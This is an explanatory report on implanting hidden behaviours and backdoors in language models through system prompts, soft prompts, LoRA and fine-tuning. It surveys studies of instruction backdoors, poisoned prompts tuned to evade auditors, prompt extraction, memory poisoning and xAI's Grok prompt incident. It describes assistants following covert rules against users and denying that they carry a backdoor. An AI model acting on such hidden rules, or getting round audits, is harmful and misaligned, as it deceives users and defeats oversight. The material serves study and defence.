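# Hard prompts, soft prompts and fine-tuning as ways to implant hidden behaviour in language models

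## Three ways to hide a behaviour in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, adds one fragment to the passage, and repeats. Billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, determine these probabilities, and developers set them by training the model on very large amounts of text. To adapt the finished model to a particular job, a company can put instructions before each user's message or train the model a little further. Both techniques can also be used to make the model behave in ways that users aren't told about.

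A *hidden behaviour* is one that someone deliberately gives a model without its users or deployers knowing. It is a *backdoor* if it appears only under a chosen condition, called the *trigger*, such as a rare word, a style of writing or a whole topic.

Suppose an assistant answers questions of every kind but recommends one brand of olive oil whenever a user asks for a recipe. The trigger is a topic, so users set it off without knowing. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes cases like this from the older kind, in which the attacker supplies the trigger. When the triggers are common words, the users themselves are the victims. A designer could put the olive-oil behaviour in a written instruction, a short series of learned vectors, or the model's weights.

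### One message on its way through the model

A user types a request for a lentil soup recipe. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token at the model's input. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier positions into each position, and a small network that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, another matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a token, the software appends it to the input, and the model runs again. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language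 Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this as the architecture that many models share, despite differences in detail.

A *hard prompt* is an instruction added to the model's input text in ordinary tokens. It most often goes in the *system prompt*, the text that a developer places before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. For the olive-oil assistant, the developer writes a sentence or two telling the model to name the brand in recipes and to answer everything else normally. Those words become embeddings like any others and influence the answer through the attention step, without changing the model file.

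A *soft prompt* enters one step later, as a short series of learned vectors that the software puts in front of the user's embeddings, where an instruction's embeddings would otherwise go. Training adjusts these vectors to make the brand turn up in recipes, while the model's other parameters stay fixed. Unlike the embeddings of a written instruction, which must come from the model's lookup table of one vector per vocabulary token, these vectors can be anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space, so they need not correspond to any words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to each learned vector. They found clusters of related words but could make little sense of the sequences as a whole.

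Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a developer trains the model further on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. To build the olive-oil assistant this way, someone collects recipe requests with answers that name the brand, and mixes them with ordinary questions and answers. Training examples altered or added to teach the model a hidden behaviour are called *poisoned data*. After training, the input is just the user's message, with no added text or vectors, but the changed weights produce different probabilities.

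*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learn only an addition to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Here 8 is the *rank*. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can keep $A$ and $B$ as a small separate file (an adapter) or add their product to $W_0$. Adding it gives a model of the same shape and speed as the original, with no separate part to notice.

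Some researchers divide these methods differently. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts attacks into full-parameter fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning and no fine-tuning. Soft prompts would then belong with LoRA, as they do in Xiao and Zhu's classification. The methods also overlap in practice, since a designer can combine them or train a prompt's effect into the weights.

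### What training adjusts

Training needs a measure of how far the model is from the wanted answer. The standard one is the *negative log-likelihood*. For an input $x$ and a desired answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each term is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Say the recipe has reached the point where the brand name belongs, and the name is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the term is 3.9. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. The training software works out in which direction to nudge each adjustable number so that the sum falls, nudges them all slightly, and repeats with other examples. In supervised fine-tuning the sum usually runs over the answer only, as Xiao and Zhu explain, and the user's words contribute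 nothing to it.

The methods differ in which numbers the training software adjusts. With a written system prompt, it adjusts none, and a person drafts an instruction, reads some of the model's answers and revises the instruction. With a soft prompt, the software adjusts the prompt's vectors and keeps the model's weights $\theta$ fixed. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of $\theta$, while LoRA adjusts only the matrices $A$ and $B$.

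The term "hard prompt" is ambiguous. Xiao and Zhu use it for text that a person can read and understand. But *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts* (2023) defines hard prompt *tuning* as a search for discrete tokens which, when attached to a query, give the best results. A program does this search, and the string it finds need not read as a sentence. The search is difficult because there is no halfway point between two tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{45}$ strings of length ten. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) partly avoids this difficulty by optimising continuous vectors and projecting them back onto real tokens. Both kinds of hard prompt consist of ordinary tokens and leave the weights unchanged, but a reviewer who could easily spot a written instruction might not be able to interpret a machine-searched string.

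A backdoor needs two things from training at once: the behaviour when the trigger is present, and normal answers when it is absent. The usual objective is therefore a weighted sum. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(x, y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(\hat{x}, y^{*})\big]$$

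The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over examples, $\hat{x}$ is an input with the trigger, and $y^{*}$ is the answer the attacker wants. In the text-generation experiments, $y^{*}$ is a normal answer with the attacker's content attached, much like the olive-oil assistant's good recipe with a recommendation added. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary quality. Without the clean term, nothing in training would stop the model from mentioning the brand in answers on unrelated topics, such as tax law.

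Other papers, including *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) and *ELBA-Bench* (2025), give the clean loss a weight of one and multiply the backdoor loss by a factor $\lambda$. The two versions have the same solutions when $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.2 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.25. The objective also applies to LoRA and soft prompts; only the symbol under "min" changes.

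Someone who only contributes training data sets $\alpha$ indirectly, through the number of poisoned examples they add. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines the *poisoning rate* as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set. If training weights all examples equally, the average loss over the whole set is the weighted sum above, with $\alpha$ equal to the poisoning rate. For example, if 100 of the 10,000 training examples are poisoned, $\alpha$ is 0.01.

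Two rates measure whether the backdoor works. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The *false activation rate*, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears. If the brand turns up in 180 of 200 recipes and in 5 of 1,000 other answers, the ASR is 90% and the false activation rate is 0.5%. Both rates are needed because an assistant that mentioned the brand in every answer would have an ASR of 100%.

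### How much each method changes

The sizes here are for a model with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions of Llama 2 7B. The soft prompt has 20 vectors, since Lester and colleagues found only marginal gains beyond that length. LoRA has rank 8 and applies to two matrices in each layer, or 64 in all. Each matrix needs $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ new numbers.

| Method | Numbers adjusted | Share of the model | Storage at two bytes per number |
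|---|---|---|---|
| Written system prompt | 0 | 0 | the text itself |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | about 0.001% | 164 kilobytes |
| LoRA, rank 8, 64 matrices | 4,194,304 | about 0.06% | 8.4 megabytes |
| Full fine-tuning | about 7 billion | 100% | 14 gigabytes |

*Prefix tuning*, a relative of the soft prompt, puts learned vectors in front of the input to every layer. With 20 vectors per layer, it would need about 2.6 million learned numbers in this model.

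These counts are a poor guide to what a change can accomplish. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts lagged behind full fine-tuning in small models but matched it in a model with 11 billion parameters. But in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, Hu and colleagues found that a soft prompt reached only 63.1% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning and 73.4% for a LoRA of similar size. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the soft prompt came within a percentage point of full fine-tuning. So the gap seems to depend on the task as well as the model. None of these tests involved a hidden behaviour, and naming a brand of oil is presumably much easier than writing database queries.

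The number of trained parameters does not directly determine how much computation training takes. To train 20 vectors, the software still has to run every example forwards through all 32 frozen layers and carry the error signal back through them. Training fewer parameters mostly saves memory and storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, still far more than a home computer has.

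### Who could do it

Someone building a custom assistant needs the least access to the model. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe host thousands of assistants that consist largely of a system prompt on top of someone else's model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform prepends that prompt to every query. An account and a text box are enough to build the olive-oil assistant, but not to use a soft prompt, because a text box does not accept vectors and training them requires access to the model's internal calculations.

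A redistributor of model files can use every method. *BackFlush* (2026) describes someone who downloads a clean model from a public host such as Hugging Face, implants a backdoor and uploads the result for others to use. Wei and colleagues consider a supplier who hides the behaviour either in a LoRA adapter or in a system prompt inside the model's configuration, where the organisation that deploys the model does not see it. In the second case, the supplier uses a plain text instruction to deceive the deployer as well as the users. The redistributor controls the whole training procedure, including the loss and the value of $\alpha$, and can test the backdoor before release, but must still persuade somebody to download the file.

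A contributor of training data has no access to the model. The contributor slips examples into a dataset and waits for someone else to train on it, using a procedure the contributor may not know and cannot change. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this *data poisoning* and reserves *model poisoning* for attackers who control the training and hand over a finished model. It criticises papers for using "poisoning" for both, although the risks differ considerably.

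The contributor's examples also have to get past anyone who checks the data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two kinds of attack on classifiers. In a *dirty-label* attack, the poisoned example carries a wrong answer, which a careful reader can catch. In a *clean-label* attack, the answer is right, and the attacker relies on the model to associate the trigger with it. Clean-label attacks on classifiers are hard to carry out. The olive-oil case is similar but easier, because a sound recipe that mentions a brand is not wrong, and the request needs no strange word inserted into it.

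### Cost, persistence, stealth and detectability

Four criteria are useful for comparing the methods. *Resources* are the computing power, data, skill and access to the model or its training set that the designer needs. Access is often the scarcest of these.

*Persistence* is how long the behaviour lasts through new conversations, model updates and further training. Fendley and colleagues measure it as the attack success rate after a stated change to the model, such as fine-tuning on clean data. This works well for a behaviour in the weights. A system prompt is different because it lasts only as long as the platform keeps inserting it, but its author can reuse the same text with a later model. A soft prompt is harder to reuse. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* points out that models differ in the size of their embeddings and in what the numbers represent, so vectors learned for one model do not work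 in another.

*Stealth* is how little the hidden behaviour shows in ordinary use, and *detectability* is how reliably a specified test, with specified access, finds it. Papers often conflate the two. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean resistance to detection, while others use it to mean a small share of poisoned data. They also distinguish the stealth of the poisoned inputs from that of the finished model.

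Hidden system prompts are almost perfectly stealthy in ordinary use, since the user sees only answers. But Yang and colleagues used adversarial queries to extract the system prompts of over 80% of the 1,200 deployed applications they tested on six platforms. Thousands of cooks could miss an olive-oil instruction that one tester could extract with the right question. Conversely, if the brand recommendation is trained into the weights and is clumsy enough, every cook may find it suspicious, while a scanner that looks for rare trigger words finds nothing because there are none.

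How easily a defender can detect the behaviour also depends on what they have access to. The defender in *Unmasking Backdoors* has a suspect model and a private set of clean test examples, but no trusted original to compare it with and no knowledge of the trigger. A defender who had the original could subtract its weights from the suspect model's. A merged rank-8 LoRA would then show up as a change of rank 8 or less in each affected matrix, although the subtraction alone would not show that the change had anything to do with olive oil.

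## Hidden instructions in custom assistants

A developer can put a backdoor in a custom assistant just by adding a rule to its system prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the first full test of this method in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024). Their attacker builds an assistant for a useful job, such as screening text messages for spam, and offers it to companies that plug it into their own software. The attacker writes the prompt but does not control the underlying model.

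The prompts followed an ordinary format: a task description, the extra rule, a few worked examples and then the text to classify. The rule specified an answer to give when the text met a certain condition. In the simplest version, the condition was a nonsense word in the text. In another, it was a sentence structure, so "Because it rained, we were late" would trigger the backdoor but "We were late because it rained" would not. In the last, it was a topic, so the assistant might, for example, label all world news as negative in tone, whatever its real tone. A topic trigger works without any change to the input, but the model has to recognise the topic before it can apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write down the topic first and then the tone.

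They tested six models, all now several generations old: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. The five datasets contained film reviews to judge as positive or negative, SMS messages to screen for spam, news stories and encyclopaedia entries to sort by subject, and Amazon reviews to sort by product type.

### Attack success and ordinary accuracy

The backdoor triggered by the nonsense word worked on every SMS message that contained it, in all six models (an ASR of 1.000). Random guessing would score 0.5, because the task has only two possible answers. The encyclopaedia entries are a harder test, with 14 categories. GPT-4 reached at least 0.999 on them, while Llama 2 ranged from 0.574 to 0.891, depending on the attacker's target category.

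Sentence-structure triggers worked less well on the same entries, scoring 0.381 to 0.590 for Llama 2 and 0.851 to 0.919 for GPT-4. How well a topic trigger worked depended on whether the model could recognise the topic. GPT-4 scored 0.93 or more when the trigger was a news subject, but only 0.585 and 0.690 when it was any legitimate (non-spam) text message, a category the models had trouble identifying. The chance level was 0.5.

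Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary inputs as negligible, which is fair for most of their results. However, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on untriggered SMS messages fell from 0.943 to 0.835 when the attacker's chosen answer was "spam". Users might well notice an assistant that gets about one message in six wrong. The researchers measured accuracy rather than a false activation rate, but the two overlap in a classifier because a false activation usually produces a wrong answer.

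They also tried tasks with longer answers. Here the trigger word was supposed to make the assistant refuse to help or, in mathematics, give a preset number. In translation, this worked at least 99% of the time in all six models. Summarising and mathematics separated the small models from the large ones:

| Model | SMS accuracy, clean prompt | SMS accuracy, backdoored prompt | SMS ASR | Summarising ASR | Mathematics ASR |
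|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.800 | 0.785 | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.510 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.275 | 0.120 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.842 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.085 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.845 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.943 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |

### Why following instructions well makes this easier

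A backdoor rule is a conditional instruction, and legitimate prompts contain many of these, such as "answer in French if the customer writes in French" or "pass refund requests to a human." Developers want models to follow such rules reliably, and a model that does will usually follow the attacker's rule too, because little in the wording distinguishes it from a legitimate one.

Two other experiments fit this explanation. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed the rule and included two mislabelled examples among the four worked examples. ASR on film reviews fell to between 0.395 and 0.530, about chance level, so the backdoor depended on a stated rule. In the other, they put the rule inside a 1,084-word prompt. Mistral 7B's ASR fell from 0.895 to 0.390, but GPT-4 stayed at 1.000 and Claude 3 Haiku at 0.993.

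This also makes the weakness hard to remove through training. A provider could train its model to ignore suspicious conditional rules, but the model would then probably ignore some legitimate ones too.

### Reviewing prompts before publication

The platform can read the prompt even if users can't. To test whether automated review would work, Zhang and colleagues added a plain backdoor rule to each of 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and had language models look for it. In the first test, the models judged each prompt as a whole, and the researchers assumed, in the platform's favour, that it already knew the attacker's rule. GPT-4 caught 84.8% of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 25.3% of the clean ones. GPT-3.5 caught only 49.0% of the backdoored prompts.

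Checking sentence by sentence worked much better. The reviewing model looked for any sentence written to manipulate the output under some condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both found every planted rule, with false alarm rates of 0.058 and 0.077. Presumably an odd sentence stands out more when the model doesn't have to sum up the purpose of the whole prompt.

OpenAI had counted more than 3 million custom assistants by then. At a false positive rate of 0.058, GPT-3.5 would wrongly flag about 174,000 of them, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the check is impractical. They also consider it not feasible for people to read all 3 million prompts, because adults read 170 to 280 words a minute.

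Both conclusions seem too pessimistic. Suppose a prompt averages 300 words and a reviewer reads 230 words a minute. Reading the 174,000 flagged prompts would take about 3,800 hours, or two working years. Reading all 3 million would take about 65,000 hours, or 33 working years, which a large company could pay for. Judging the prompts is harder than reading them, because a reviewer has to decide whether an odd rule is malicious, and nearly all the flagged prompts will be harmless if backdoors are rare.

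### What a user can do

A company that uses someone else's assistant sees only its inputs and outputs. It can screen the inputs with ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't belong. In the news stories, ONION detected the nonsense-word trigger 97% of the time but the sentence-structure trigger only 19% of the time. A topic trigger adds no out-of-place words for ONION to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried preceding each input with a line telling the model to ignore special instructions. This helped in most cases, but sometimes hardly at all. With the word trigger, GPT-3.5's ASR fell from 0.998 to 0.985. For the topic trigger, they report that the average ASR of the five models other than GPT-4 fell from 0.980 to 0.617. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with their main results, where those models had ASRs between 0.490 and 0.875 with the same dataset, trigger and target.

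*SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a later defence, prompts the model to pick out the phrases relevant to the task and score how strongly each one points towards each possible answer. The model then discards scores that lie far from the rest and averages what remains. This relies on a side effect of the backdoor. If the hidden rule ties a nonsense word to "negative", the model also scores the word itself as negative, and that score stands out from those of the other phrases.

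Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3, against the three kinds of trigger above and an attack that plants a false step in the model's reasoning. On average, 25.13% of attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on clean inputs was 87.15%. That is better than simply asking the model to ignore special instructions. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers to score, which open-ended requests, such as one for a lentil soup recipe, don't have.

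### Poisoned prompts without a visible rule

Sentence-by-sentence review works only if a sentence states the condition. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) showed that a prompt can sometimes work without such a sentence. In the attack, the victim downloads a ready-made system prompt from a public marketplace and can read every word of it. The prompt is meant to make the model answer one chosen question wrongly, however the user phrases it, and leave other answers unchanged.

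An automated search finds such prompts using only the target model's outputs. A model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and the search keeps the versions that score well on both aims. It then tries small changes to individual words. The search costs about $2 for each question the attacker wants to corrupt. The resulting prompt reads like general advice on answering questions and shares almost no wording with the target question.

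In one experiment, Pham and Le chose trivia questions that each model normally got right, then tested new phrasings of them along with 1,000 unrelated questions. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With GPT-4o-mini, the score on ten target questions fell from 99 under an ordinary prompt to 52, while the score on other questions rose from 68 to 71.

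The open models' scores fell more on questions that weren't targeted. Llama 2 13B fell from 97 to 33 on the target questions and from 85 to 67 on the others. That 18-point loss is too large to call "minimal degradation", as the abstract does. A user who compared the prompt with an ordinary one would have good reason to drop it, even without suspecting a backdoor.

Steering a model towards a particular false answer was less reliable. When Qwen2.5 7B had to choose between two options, it picked the attacker's answer 72% of the time, against 40% under an ordinary prompt. When it answered in its own words, the figures were 61% and 58%, so the poisoned prompt added very little. GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer 84% of the time in its own words, but on only ten questions, and Pham and Le give no ordinary-prompt figure for comparison.

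These prompts did best at evading detection. Four automated checks, including one by GPT-5, each flagged fewer than 7% of them, whereas GPT-5 flagged about 81% of prompts from an older method that produces gibberish. Having another model rewrite the whole prompt only lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score for the attacker's answer in the two-option test from 73 to 64. But Pham and Le didn't test whether people would notice anything wrong with the prompts, and they tried only single questions, not longer conversations.

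### Coding assistants in 2026

The models in these tests are old. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden instructions on newer ones, namely GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large. Some instructions made the assistant call vulnerable code safe, some made it include a link to a fake website in its comments on code, and others made it write code with a known security flaw.

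In this study, a language model drafted each instruction and revised it over up to 20 rounds, using reports on how suspicious the draft looked and how well it worked with and without the trigger. A run took 5 to 95 minutes and cost $0.41 to $23.21.

Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.927 for calling vulnerable code safe and 0.945 for adding the link. For the two kinds of flawed code, it was 0.887 and 0.575. A plain rule like those Zhang and colleagues used did about as well on the first two tasks and slightly worse on the others. With a clean prompt, the triggers almost never produced the attacker's output. So newer models still follow hidden rules, and an attacker can make a rule less obvious with little loss of success.

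The results only partly support the idea that more capable models are more vulnerable. GPT-5.4 scored 1.000 on three of the four tests and Mistral Large scored between 0.300 and 0.852. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 called vulnerable code safe in 0.889 of triggered cases with Python and in only 0.048 to 0.211 with C++, C, JavaScript and Go. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.548 and 0.842 in those four languages. Chen and colleagues had tuned the instructions on Python samples, which may explain why both models scored lower in the other languages, but not why Claude's score fell so much further.

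There were usually no false activations. The worst case was Mistral Large, which gave the attacker's answer on 25.9% of untriggered inputs in the vulnerability task.

Automated review has improved since 2024, at least against plain rules. As an auditor, GPT-5.4 caught the older word, sentence-structure and topic rules every time and raised no false alarms. The only clean prompts in that comparison were the harmless counterparts of the attacks, so it is weaker evidence about false alarms than the earlier test on 198 real prompts. Against the refined instructions, audits failed 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and model. Three published defences, including ONION, missed 40% to 80% of the refined instructions aimed at GPT-5.4.

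These failure rates assume an attacker who can test every draft against an auditor. When Chen and colleagues removed that feedback from the search, with Mistral Large as the target, the audit caught every instruction. A platform that reviews prompts with a publicly available model therefore lets attackers test their drafts against that model before submitting them.

Chen and colleagues propose a different kind of audit, which they haven't yet tested. The auditor would extract each conditional rule from the prompt and run the assistant on pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the condition holds. If the condition alone makes the output unsafe, the auditor would send the prompt for further review. This could expose a rule that sounds harmless, because the auditor judges the rule by its effect, not its wording. The audit wouldn't help with the prompts that Pham and Le built, which contain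 no stated condition to extract.

### When the operator writes the hidden instruction

In all these studies the attacker is outside the platform or the company that deploys the assistant. But a business can also instruct its assistant to act against its own customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines this case and cites a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. Because the business owns the system, a platform rule against tampering doesn't obviously apply.

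*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both people and language models to review 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial products. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One told the model to work a person's information into its answers and never reveal that it was doing so. Most of the paper's examples always apply and have no secret trigger, so they are evidence of hidden behaviour in general more than of backdoors. Nearly all the products also had instructions that protected users, often in the same prompt as the harmful ones.

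Lin and colleagues want developers to submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would review them in confidence before release. Confidential review would answer the usual objection that publishing a prompt gives away trade secrets and helps attackers. It would still require a way to confirm that the prompt in use is the one the auditor approved.

### Recovering a concealed prompt

An investigator without the operator's cooperation can try to extract the prompt. Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from most of the applications they tested, and about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions not to. Since the true prompts were secret, they asked developers to confirm the leaks where possible. Otherwise, they accepted a leak only if at least seven of ten repeated queries gave consistent text and two people independently agreed.

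They also studied why the instruction to keep quiet so often fails. In the three open models they examined, when a leak succeeded, attention shifted from the defensive instruction to the attacker's query, starting with the first output token. The raw attention scores for the two differed only slightly, but softmax greatly widened the gap.

A leak may not give the investigator the whole prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, but they counted an attempt as successful if repeated tries gave similar descriptions. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim. Another 68% were loose accounts of the model's identity and general principles, which are unlikely to include a specific rule such as one about olive oil.

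In a separate test with known prompts on four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast), the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding a simple "do not reveal" instruction lowered the average similarity by 6%, and adding a detailed description of known extraction methods lowered it by 18.4%.

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 150 prompts of roughly 100 to more than 4,000 tokens and found that longer ones were harder to recover. Recovery also got worse when the user could see only the final answer and not the model's reasoning or tool use.

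Li and colleagues also show that similarity scores can mislead. They compared an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events with a version that tells the assistant to refuse. The two scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a version with the right meaning in a different format scored 27. High overlap could also hide the loss of a planted rule. If the rule takes up 20 words of a 1,000-word prompt, an investigator could recover 98% of the text and still miss it.

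Chen and colleagues asked the assistants whether they had a backdoor, repeating the question five times for each instruction. Assistants with the older plain rules answered yes every time, while those with the refined instructions answered no in at least three of the five attempts.

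## How long a hidden text instruction lasts

How long a hidden text instruction lasts depends on where it is stored and who looks there. It seems easier to get rid of than anything trained into a model, because deleting the text ends the behaviour. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, where a table comparing attack methods lists poisoned training as surviving a reload of the model and an injected system prompt as not surviving one. The second entry is hard to accept for a prompt that a platform keeps on its server and adds to every query, because the text still reaches the model after a restart.

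### Grok in May 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers public posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. The Associated Press reported on 17 May 2025 that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

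xAI said in a statement late on Thursday that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. VentureBeat reproduced the statement in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording of the change.

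Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it presented as the exact instruction, which Futurism printed in *Smoking Gun?*. The supposed instruction was to accept the claim as real and reflect it in answers "even if the query is unrelated". A chatbot can invent an account of its own prompt, so this is weak evidence, but such wording would explain the replies about baseball. Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended. Under either explanation, the hidden behaviour had no working trigger to limit it to relevant queries.

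Users noticed the same day and shared screenshots. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI said when the change was made but not when it was reversed.

The instruction was hidden from users, who could not see the prompt, and from the colleagues who should have reviewed the change. Its effects were public because Grok posted them under unrelated questions, which is probably why the instruction lasted only hours. An instruction to name a brand of olive oil in recipes would not lead users to share screenshots, and could stay in the prompt until somebody read it.

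xAI promised stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication helps only if the public copy matches the one in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI again blamed instructions in the prompt, which the Californian broadcaster KION reported had been active for 16 hours. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this sentence was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand.

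### False memories

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. In some, including ChatGPT, the model calls a tool that saves a note. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. When the user comes back, software selects some of the notes and adds them to the model's input as ordinary text.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who has no access to the notes, the model or the later conversation, and controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read, such as a web page or a code repository. Text in the document induces the assistant to save a false statement about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which is very close to the olive-oil case. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it in a later conversation and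 acts on it.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 700 pairs, each containing a document and an attacker's goal. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. Five hundred of the goals concerned conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences or beliefs, and the other 200 concerned actions an assistant takes with software tools.

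When the models saved their own notes, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the conversational goals and Claude stored 64.2%. For actions, the rates ranged from 97.0% for GPT-5.4 to 6.5% for Claude. A separate memory program stored fewer of the goals with every model.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 400 of the goals in new conversations without the document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the goal and half were not. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

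| | Conversation, related request | Conversation, unrelated request | Actions, related request | Actions, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored note retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Note used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| All three steps succeed | 41.0–73.9% | 0.0–1.0% | 3.0–66.0% | 0.0–5.0% |

The 60–89% range highlighted in the paper's abstract covers only notes that an assistant had already stored and retrieved. Claude acted on 60% of such notes when the request was related, but it stored only 6.5% of the action goals, so the whole attack could not succeed more often than that. Multiplying the three average rates can also overstate the attack's success. For GPT-5.4's actions on related requests, the product is 79%, yet no model's overall rate was above 66.0%. Perhaps the goals that are easiest to store are not the ones that models most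 readily act on.

The rates are much higher for related requests because a note has to pass two filters, and both favour relevant notes. The first is retrieval. A common method turns the request and each note into vectors and picks the notes whose vectors are most similar to the request's. In the main experiments, a language model chose the notes instead, and it also favoured relevant ones. With either method, a note about cooking oil will seldom be retrieved when the user asks about tax.

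The second filter is whether the model uses the notes it is given. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false preference looks like useful background to a related request, so the model can follow it and still do what the user asked. With an unrelated request, following the note would mean departing from the task. Some assistants, including ChatGPT as the paper describes it, put every saved note into every conversation, so only this second filter applies.

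This makes a false memory much harder to notice than Grok's instruction, which led Grok to bring up South Africa in unrelated answers. A false memory mostly affects answers where it seems relevant, so its subject works as a trigger even though the attacker never wrote a condition.

Each test covered one later conversation of three to six turns, or one later task. The results show that a note can carry an instruction from one session to the next, but not how long it would stay in use. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three commercial products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. These figures don't give a typical success rate, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

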